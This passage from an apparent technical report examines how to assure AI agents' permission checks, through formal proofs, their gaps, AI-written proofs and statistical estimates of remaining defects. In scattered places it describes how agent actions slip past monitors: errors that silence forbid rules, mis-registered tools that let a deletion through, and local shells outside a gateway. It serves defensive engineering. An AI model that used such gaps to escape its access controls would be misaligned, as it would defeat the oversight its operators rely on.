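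*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) addresses shell commands, where OpenClaw's policy went wrong by judging a command from its text. Tether runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system, records what it does, and keeps the results only if the policy allows the recorded actions. It also marks any copy of a private file as private, so a later attempt to upload the copy fails. The team wrote the policy language in Lean, which lets them prove that a policy satisfies a stated rule, such as no network access after the agent has read a sensitive file.

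In tests on two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every harmful run that was in scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. Runs were out of scope if they involved background services or databases that Tether can't trace in detail, or if the harm broke no rule about where data may go. The 100% block rate therefore measures how well the method works within its assumptions, and a team would have to find out how much of its own agents' work falls outside them.

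### Specifications that leave something out

A proof guarantees what its theorem states, which may be less than the theorem's name suggests. Cedar's theorem "forbid trumps permit" applies to forbid policies that are satisfied. Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. Ignoring a permit policy can only make Cedar stricter, but ignoring a forbid policy can let through a request that the policy should have blocked, if another policy permits it. The theorem is still true in that case, because the forbid policy was never satisfied.

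Cedar's validator exists partly to prevent evaluation errors. If it accepts a policy, and requests have the expected form, evaluation never causes a type error. Other errors can still occur, such as a sum too large for Cedar's integers. A reviewer of a forbid rule therefore needs to ask what happens when the rule can't be evaluated, even though the evaluator has been proved correct.

Shivakumar and colleagues describe a policy that needed repeated repair, even though the software would have enforced each version correctly. The policy was meant to let an agent send Alice the public parts of a report, once. The original version required the message to be public and the address to come from a trusted directory, but it also let the agent send Alice public text unrelated to the report. They added a rule that the text must come from the tool that removes private fields. The agent could still run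 that tool on some other document, so they needed a second rule restricting the tool's input.

They also separate two properties that a developer could easily confuse when changing a policy. One is that everything the agent could do before still works, and the other is that nothing forbidden becomes possible. They wrote 51 policy changes to test their checks for the first property. The checks certified all 21 changes that had it and none of the 30 that didn't. But raising the sending limit from one message to two also passes, because every earlier workflow still works, even though the task was meant to rule out a second message. A developer who saw only "certified" might think the change was safe.

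Solvers can detect some errors in a specification without knowing what its author wanted. AWS's analysis flags rules that allow every request and rules that contradict themselves, such as one that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". It can't tell that a refund limit of $10,000 should have been $1,000, because a rule with either limit is consistent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes more generally that a policy can leave safety gaps even when the software enforces it correctly.

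### Differences between the model and the code

Cedar's proofs apply to the Lean model, while applications run the Rust code. Random tests that compare the two make a difference less likely but can't rule one out. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their random tests missed. For three, the tests never produced an input that would trigger the bug. Another three involved malformed input, which the generators didn't systematically produce, and the last three were in functions the tests never called.

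One of the nine bugs was in the Rust version of `in`, the operator that determines whether a user belongs to a group or a file belongs to a folder. A solver could have proved that every allowed write is in the project folder, even though the Rust code differed from the model on which files that folder contains. The developers fixed the bug before they released Cedar as open source, and Disselkoen and colleagues don't say whether it ever led to a wrong decision. It is still the clearest published example of why a proof about a model doesn't automatically apply to the product.

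AWS could have avoided the gap by running the Lean code itself. The team decided against it because Lean had few libraries and few experienced developers, and because the C code that Lean generates would be hard to debug. Agenra and the Tether prototype do run their Lean code, so they depend on Lean's compiler or evaluator instead.

A less formal proof can also cover a safeguard that the software lacks. Uchibeke gives an algorithm for authorizing tool calls and a short written proof that it has the required properties. The algorithm sends a call to a person if the agent's credential requires approval, but the published implementation doesn't include that step yet.

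### The code around the proof

The best evidence on what goes wrong in verified software comes from outside access control. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs that coordinate several computers. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer that connects the verified code to the operating system and network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

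Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered. This suggests that the proofs removed the kind of defect they targeted, although three research systems are a small sample. Most of the 16 bugs they did find came from wrong assumptions at the boundaries between verified and unverified code, so a team with a verified permission check should concentrate its review there. They also built a testing tool for those boundaries that detected 13 of the bugs.

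In agent software, the equivalent boundary is between the evaluator and the tools. AWS's gateway checks all tool traffic that passes through it, but it can't control a local shell that the agent can use directly. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), where a system enforces its policy determines which operations it can detect and which effects it can block.

The evaluator can also allow a call whose description is false. Shivakumar and colleagues tested a batch tool that a developer had registered with fewer effects than it had. The monitor allowed a call that then deleted something the registration didn't mention. The decision was correct for the call as described, but the description was wrong, and no proof covered it.

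The papers on both verified systems list the components that must still be trusted. For Tether, these are the operating system's kernel, the tracing of system calls, the disposable file system, the network proxy, the translation from recorded events to actions, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. For Agenra, they include the Python code that translates policies and calls the tools. The Agenra paper says that none of its proofs covers the complete integration. Neither system therefore has an end-to-end proof of complete mediation.

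A team can make up for part of this by running the tools in a sandbox. The team then relies on the operating system's enforcement, which many more people have tested than have tested any one agent's tool code.

### Proofs written by AI agents

Formal proof used to take too much work for most software, and many teams still couldn't spare the 505 hours that Torlak's proofs took. AI agents are quickly reducing the work required. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports that dozens of agents took 24 days to produce a machine-checked version of a mathematical proof of about 15,000 pages. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes agents that formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

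Agents can now do the same for software. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a general coding agent proved every targeted lemma (an intermediate theorem) in four collections of proofs, three in the proof assistant Coq and one in Lean. The software around the agent rejected any proof that left a step unproved or dropped a target lemma.

In authorization, AI has so far done more to write policies than to prove policy evaluators correct. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a model to turn an agent's written instructions into Cedar policies, and AWS's gateway offers a similar translation from plain language. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a newer AWS service, available in preview in December 2026. A model drafts an agent's policies from company documents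 and logs of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicts and ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access, and people approve the policies.

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof, so people can trust an AI-written proof without reading it, but they still have to read the theorem. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) explains that a successful check in Lean establishes correctness relative to the statement and everything it depends on. For example, the theorem that every allowed write lies inside the project folder is true of a policy that allows no writes. It's also true of any policy if somebody has defined "inside" so loosely that every path qualifies.

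*A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes a program that learns a pattern by asking questions. Claude Code wrote some of the theorems and proofs, and the authors reviewed every change. According to the paper, the human reviewer's remaining task is to check that the theorems express the intended properties.

Checking that the formal policy matches the intended one matters more when the same model writes the policy, the code and the proof. If the model gets wrong which refunds need approval, all three will contain the same error and the proof will still pass. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a translation from plain language to a formal policy is trustworthy only if the two agree on every decision in every state the system can reach, and that researchers can't yet guarantee this. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, advises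 engineers to check what the specification means before they generate the code and the proof.

Some tools make that check easier by showing people decisions instead of formulas. Greenlight lists the recorded tool calls that a proposed policy would block. Agenra looks for forbidden sequences of calls and also for a useful one, and reports "vacuous" if it finds neither, so a policy that refuses everything doesn't count as a success. A reviewer who doesn't know formal logic can spot a wrong decision in these examples, but the examples reveal only the mistakes they happen to cover.

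A specification can also be much shorter than the code. Cedar's evaluator, authorizer and validator take up 11,579 lines in Rust, while the whole Lean model is 1,673 lines. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 58 hours to read the Rust code and a little over eight to read the model. The reviewer has to know Lean, though, and reading the model can replace reading the Rust code only if something else establishes that the two match.

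Agents may eventually be able to prove that a permission check's production code is correct with respect to a reference that people have reviewed. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents rewrite a program to run faster, but must prove that the result is still correct with respect to a fixed reference version. If a team did this for its permission check, people could review the short reference carefully once, and again only when the intended permissions change. Agents could then rewrite the production code without adding to the reviewers' work, except where the code connects to the tools.

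## Estimating the defects that remain

After reviewing and testing its permission checks, a team still needs to know whether any defects are left. A simple probability model shows how the chance that defects remain depends on the code and the review. The numbers in the worked examples are invented.

### A simple model

Suppose that modules of a certain kind contain *m* defects on average, and that the number in any one module follows a Poisson distribution. This distribution suits counts of things that can go wrong in many places, each with a small and independent chance. A reviewer finds each defect with probability *p*, and the author fixes whatever the reviewer finds. The number remaining then also follows a Poisson distribution, with

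expected number remaining = *m*(1 − *p*)

chance that none remain = exp(−*m*(1 − *p*)).

If *m* is 3 and *p* is 0.6, 1.2 defects remain on average, and the chance that none remain is 30%. The value 0.6 is close to the average detection rate of 57% that *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites from a literature review of inspections. Reviewers probably find a smaller share of access-control defects. If *p* is 0.3, 2.1 defects remain on average, and the chance that none remain is 12%.

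If a second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, an average of 3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.48 defects remain after both reviews, and the chance that none remain rises to 62%. For a 95% chance, the two reviews together would have to find more than 98% of the defects. Starting with better code is often easier. A module that begins with an average of 0.3 defects has an 89% chance of having none after one review at *p* = 0.6, so a small and simple design may add more assurance than another reviewer.

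The weakest assumption is that every defect is equally easy to find. Suppose that half are easy, with *p* = 0.9, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.3. One reviewer still finds 60% on average, but two reviewers now leave

1.5 × 0.1² + 1.5 × 0.7² = 0.75

defects instead of 0.48, and the chance of none falls from 62% to 47%. Nearly all the remaining defects are hard ones, which the second reviewer is also likely to miss. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved that this holds in general. If *q* is the chance of missing a particular defect, two independent applications of the same method miss an average share of

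average of *q*² = (average of *q*)² + variance of *q*.

Here that is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Repeating a method always does worse than the simple calculation predicts, unless all defects are equally hard to find.

There is direct evidence that the defects that get past reviewers are harder to find. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the AI model Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had identified before a change was merged, but only 64.2% of those they identified afterwards.

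The model also assumes that *p* stays the same however many defects there are. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on files containing different numbers of vulnerabilities. In C code, Llama 3.3 found 94% of the vulnerabilities in files that contained one and 62% in files that contained three. Newer language models may do better, but any reviewer, human or AI, may stop too early after finding a few problems.

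Defects can also come in groups, as they did when OpenClaw's adapters repeated one mistake about user names. For the same average number of remaining defects, grouping concentrates them in fewer modules, so the chance that a module has none is higher than the formula gives.

Finally, an estimate applies only to the version reviewed. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a pool of vulnerabilities that new code and upgraded components keep adding to. If each change adds 0.05 permission defects on average and review catches 60% of them, 60 changes add an average of 1.2 undiscovered defects.

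### What a review's findings show

If a team knew *m* exactly, the number of defects found and the number missed would be independent in the Poisson model, so the expected remainder would be 1.2 whether the reviewer found no defects or five. In practice, a team is unsure how faulty its code is, and the findings are evidence about that.

A gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe the uncertainty. With shape 1 and mean 3, it gives a 28% chance that *m* is below 1 and a 19% chance that it is above 5. If a review finds *F* defects, the updated estimate is

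expected number remaining = (1 − *p*) × (shape + *F*) / (shape/mean + *p*),

which is about 0.43 × (1 + *F*) when *p* is 0.6.

| Defects found and fixed | Expected number remaining | Chance that none remain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the review's result is known | 1.2 | 45% |
| 0 | 0.43 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.86 | 49% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 34% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 12% |

The team should be more worried after finding and fixing five defects than it was before the review. Fixing them helps, but finding so many suggests that the module had more defects than expected. The first row gives 45% instead of the earlier 30% because the team now allows for the possibility that the code was very good before the review.

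The estimate also depends on the strength of the initial belief. If the team had good reason to think that *m* was close to 3, it might use a gamma distribution with shape 10 and the same mean. The expected remainder would then be 1.0 after no findings and 1.5 after five. The team could base such a belief on past records. However, *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, reports that disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, so counts from earlier years probably left out many defects that already existed.

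A review with no findings is reassuring only if the reviewer read the code carefully. If that is uncertain, an approval without comments can slightly raise the expected number of remaining defects. Suppose the reviewer is equally likely to have read the code carefully, with *p* = 0.6, or to have approved it without reading it. Before the result is known, the expected number of remaining defects is 2.1. A careful reviewer would find nothing only 36% of the time, while someone who didn't read the code would always find nothing. After a review with no findings, the chance that the reviewer was careful falls to 26%, and the expected number of remaining defects rises to 2.3.

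Organizations that judge reviews against past ones face the same ambiguity. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2000), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, describe a practice of comparing each inspection with the organization's average. An unusually high defect count suggests a poor document, and an unusually low count suggests a poor inspection. The researchers point out that this works only when documents have roughly similar defect densities.

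### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, works with two reviewers who read the code separately. Suppose the first finds six defects, the second finds five, and three are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defects. If that reviewer found half of all the defects, the total is

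6 × 5 / 3 = 10.

Together they found 6 + 5 − 3 = 8 different defects, so the estimate is that two remain.

The estimate is sensitive to whether two comments describe the same defect. If the reviewers had found only two defects in common, the estimated total would be 15, with six still unfound. With four in common, the estimate of unfound defects would be 0.5. Someone has to compare the two lists carefully, especially when one mistake appears in several places. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) discusses a related problem, in which false matches between two automatically generated lists distort the estimate.

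Hard defects make the estimated total too low. Suppose there are 20 defects, half easy and half hard, with the same detection rates as before. On average, each reviewer finds 12, and both find nine of the same ones. The estimate is 12 × 12 / 9 = 16. The reviewers found 15 different defects, so the estimate implies that one remains, when five do. This shortfall of four defects makes the total 20% too low but the remainder 80% too low. A missing check that neither reviewer could have noticed has no effect on the calculation.

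Reviewers who influence each other find more of the same defects, which makes the estimate of remaining defects too low. The estimate will be too high if the reviewers specialize. For example, if one looks only for missing checks and the other only for errors in the rules, they will find few of the same defects, however thorough they are.

El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two people inspecting code with 30 defects. In one set of simulations, each person had a 45% chance of finding an easy defect and a 5% chance of finding a hard one. The researchers ran 1,000 inspections for each mix of easy and hard defects and estimated the total number of defects with Chapman's formula, which adjusts for small numbers and still gives an answer when the two people find no defects in common.

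| Hard defects among the 30 | Median error in the estimated total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% too low |
| 10 | 33% too low |
| 20 | 57% too low |
| 30 | 85% too low |

In the last row all the defects are equally hard to find, so differences in difficulty can't explain the error. The error arises because the two people seldom found any defect in common, which left almost no overlap data for the formula. This is a realistic risk for permission code, as the median overlap between reviewers in the Lucent experiment was zero.

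Briand and colleagues tested the method on real inspections, using data from professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center who had read requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. They formed every possible team of two to six people and compared the estimates with the true totals. For teams of two, three of the standard formulas gave median estimates 36%, 45% and 52% too low. No formula was accurate enough for fewer than four people. Briand and colleagues also tried multiplying the estimates by a correction factor based on the other documents, but for teams of two this made the estimates vary so much that it didn't help.

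For teams of four or more, Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife, a formula that allows for differences in difficulty between defects. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008), which used data from 73 inspectors, found that a different family of formulas worked better. There is more agreement about small numbers of defects. Walia and Carver's *The Effect of the Number of Defects on Estimates* (2008) found that capture-recapture needs at least 10 to 23 defects, depending on the formula. A short permission module may have only two or three defects.

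Capture-recapture is more useful for deciding whether to review the code again. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, Chapman's formula led to better decisions than the usual practice of never repeating an inspection. If two reviewers each find several defects but few of the same ones, a third review is probably worthwhile. An estimate that no defects remain is weaker evidence for stopping, because the method tends to underestimate.

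A project with a longer history can estimate its remaining defects from the rate at which developers fix old bugs. *PROBE* (2026) took snapshots of code repositories and collected 2,457 bugs already present in them. It estimated from the pace of fixes that developers would fix 5,200 to 5,900 bugs within five years and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. The known bugs were therefore about 26% to 47% of the estimated total. This method misses bugs that nobody ever finds, and most agent software is too new to have the necessary records.

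### Planting known defects

A team can estimate a reviewer's detection rate by planting defects in a copy of the code and counting how many the reviewer finds. According to Briand and colleagues, Mills proposed this method for testing in 1972. If a reviewer finds 8 of 10 planted defects, the estimated detection rate is 80%. If the same reviewer also finds 4 real defects, the estimated total of real defects is 4 / 0.8 = 5, so an estimated one remains.

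The estimate may be too low because planted defects may be much easier to find than real ones, an objection that Briand and colleagues cite from Musa and colleagues. If the reviewer's true detection rate for real defects were 40%, the four findings would imply a total of 10, with six remaining. Even if both kinds were equally hard to find, 10 planted defects would be a small sample. Finding eight of them is compatible with a true detection rate of about 44% to 97%.

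Defects that programmers made test reviewers better than invented ones. A team can undo an old security fix in a copy of the code and ask for a review without saying what to look for. It can also reuse the deliberate changes made to see whether a test suite catches them, such as removing a call to the permission check. A reviewer who misses a removed check has a specific weakness, even if the team planted too few defects to calculate a detection rate.

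*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested AI reviewers by giving them files that contained real vulnerabilities discovered by AI. The models could rediscover most of the vulnerabilities across multiple runs, but not in any single run. Repeating the runs found more, and dividing the same number of runs among different models found more still. This task is easier than finding a missing check somewhere in a project, because the reviewers are given the right file.

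The estimate also depends on what counts as finding a defect. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave each of three models three attempts at each of six known bugs. Human judges accepted an answer only if it correctly identified the bug's location, cause, trigger and likely effect. GPT-5.5 succeeded in five of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none, although each model proposed at least 16 candidate bugs. The study's automatic grader could not reliably tell the target bug from other problems in the same file. A team that counts any comment near a planted defect as a success will overestimate how many defects its reviewers find.

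### Tests without a failure

Testing can give an upper limit on how often a permission check fails, even when every test passes. If *n* tests are independent, as with randomly generated inputs, the probability that they all miss a fault affecting a share *f* of tool calls is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When *f* is 3/*n*, that is about exp(−3), or 5%. After *n* tests without a failure, a team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 10,000 tests the limit is 0.03%. At that limit, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would average one wrongly handled call every three or four days.

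Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make a similar calculation for software running continuously. Starting with no knowledge of its reliability, and after *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. If developers then change it, the earlier evidence counts fully only if the change introduced no new fault.

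Both calculations require the test inputs to resemble those in ordinary use. A failure rate is the combined frequency of all the inputs that the check handles wrongly, so an input that ordinary users almost never produce adds almost nothing to it. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

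An attacker who knows about a defect can go straight to the input that triggers it, so a one-in-a-billion failure in ordinary use can become a certainty. The 3/*n* limit still applies to ordinary calls, but not to calls an attacker chooses. LWN (2026) quotes a statement that an attacker can spend many months of costly human effort looking for a single bug, and that cheap AI discovery will reduce this advantage because defenders can look for the same bugs.

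The limit is therefore more useful for an agent's own mistakes than for attacks. Even for mistakes, the test calls should come from the same mix of tasks, users and models as the real calls. If a team replaces the agent's language model, the agent may make different tool calls, so earlier tests may no longer resemble ordinary use. If the agent reads emails or web pages from strangers, those strangers can influence its calls, so the team should not treat the calls as ordinary inputs.

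### Combining methods that miss different defects

Because repeated reviews tend to miss the same hard defects, a team may gain more from a different method. Return to the three defects, half easy and half hard for a reviewer. A second review leaves 0.75. Suppose the team instead uses a test method with the opposite strengths, which finds 30% of the defects that are easy to see in the code and 90% of those that are hard to see. The number remaining is then

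1.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 + 1.5 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.21,

and the chance of none is 81%. Both methods find 60% of the defects when used alone. The improvement comes entirely from the difference in what they miss, and this example is unusually favourable because the strengths are exact opposites.

Littlewood and colleagues analysed results from 27 students who checked code and 36 who tested it in an experiment on railway signalling programs. The two simulated programs contained 16 planted faults, based on ones the researchers had seen at signalling contractors. Some faults were hard for only one group. For example, 94% of testers missed one fault that only 15% of checkers missed. The researchers used these figures to calculate what pairs of people would miss.

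| Methods used | Faults left |
|---|---|
| One code check | 42.6% |
| One round of testing | 48.3% |
| Two code checks | 24.4% |
| Two rounds of testing | 30.6% |
| One code check and one round of testing | 18.9% |

If code checking and testing had missed faults independently, 20.6% would have remained, and the actual combination left slightly fewer. Testing was the weaker method by itself, but adding it to a code check still helped more than adding a second code check. However, Littlewood and colleagues note that if one method is much better than the other, using it twice can beat using each once.

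The same data show that two classes of defect are a rough approximation. When the researchers grouped the faults into two types and used the average for each, they predicted that two code checks would leave 20.7% of the faults, compared with 24.4% when they used the full data. The averages hid differences in difficulty within each type. The earlier example with easy and hard defects is therefore still too optimistic if some hard defects are much harder than others.

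A search of the whole project for missing checks complements a review of the permission rules, so it will probably add more than a second general review.

### What an assurance case adds

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has a stated property. It divides the main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends making claims explicit because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions. For a permission check, the case might look like this.

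| Part of the claim | Possible evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The rules allow only what users would approve | Review of the rules by people who know the product | Situations nobody considered |
| The check applies the rules correctly | Tests of every case, or a formal proof | Inputs or errors outside the specification |
| Every tool call goes through the check | Search of the whole project, refusal tests, a sandbox | A route that none of them covers |
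| The evidence applies to the released version | Records of the code and settings that the team examined | Changes made afterwards |

Writing the case out shows which part is weakest. Suppose a team is 90% confident in the rules, 99% confident in the check and 70% confident that every call goes through it, and has no doubt about the version. If the doubts are independent, its confidence in the whole claim is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.7, or 62%. A perfect proof of the check would raise this only to 63%, but 90% confidence that every call goes through the check would raise it to 80%. If the doubts are not independent, confidence in the whole claim could be anywhere from 59% to 70%. It can't exceed the 70% for the weakest part, however many successful reviews the other parts have had.

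These percentages are judgements, and the calculation doesn't make them more accurate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that claims about dependability are rarely certain and that expert judgement will remain important. One cautious approach is to assume the worst if the judgement is wrong. An expert might be 99% confident that a check fails on fewer than one call in 100,000. If the expert is wrong, in the worst case the check fails every time, so the overall chance of failure on the next call could be just over 1%. Almost all of that comes from the 1% doubt, so stronger evidence for the claim would help more than claiming a lower failure rate.

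Littlewood and Strigini warn against expecting too much from combining several kinds of moderate evidence. For example, a good record with earlier software and a long test without failures together give only somewhat more confidence than either alone. If a method has succeeded in all 10 of a team's earlier projects, and the team had no prior knowledge of how well it works, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that it succeeds in the next one. The team also has to know that all 10 succeeded, which is difficult when success means having no undiscovered permission defects.
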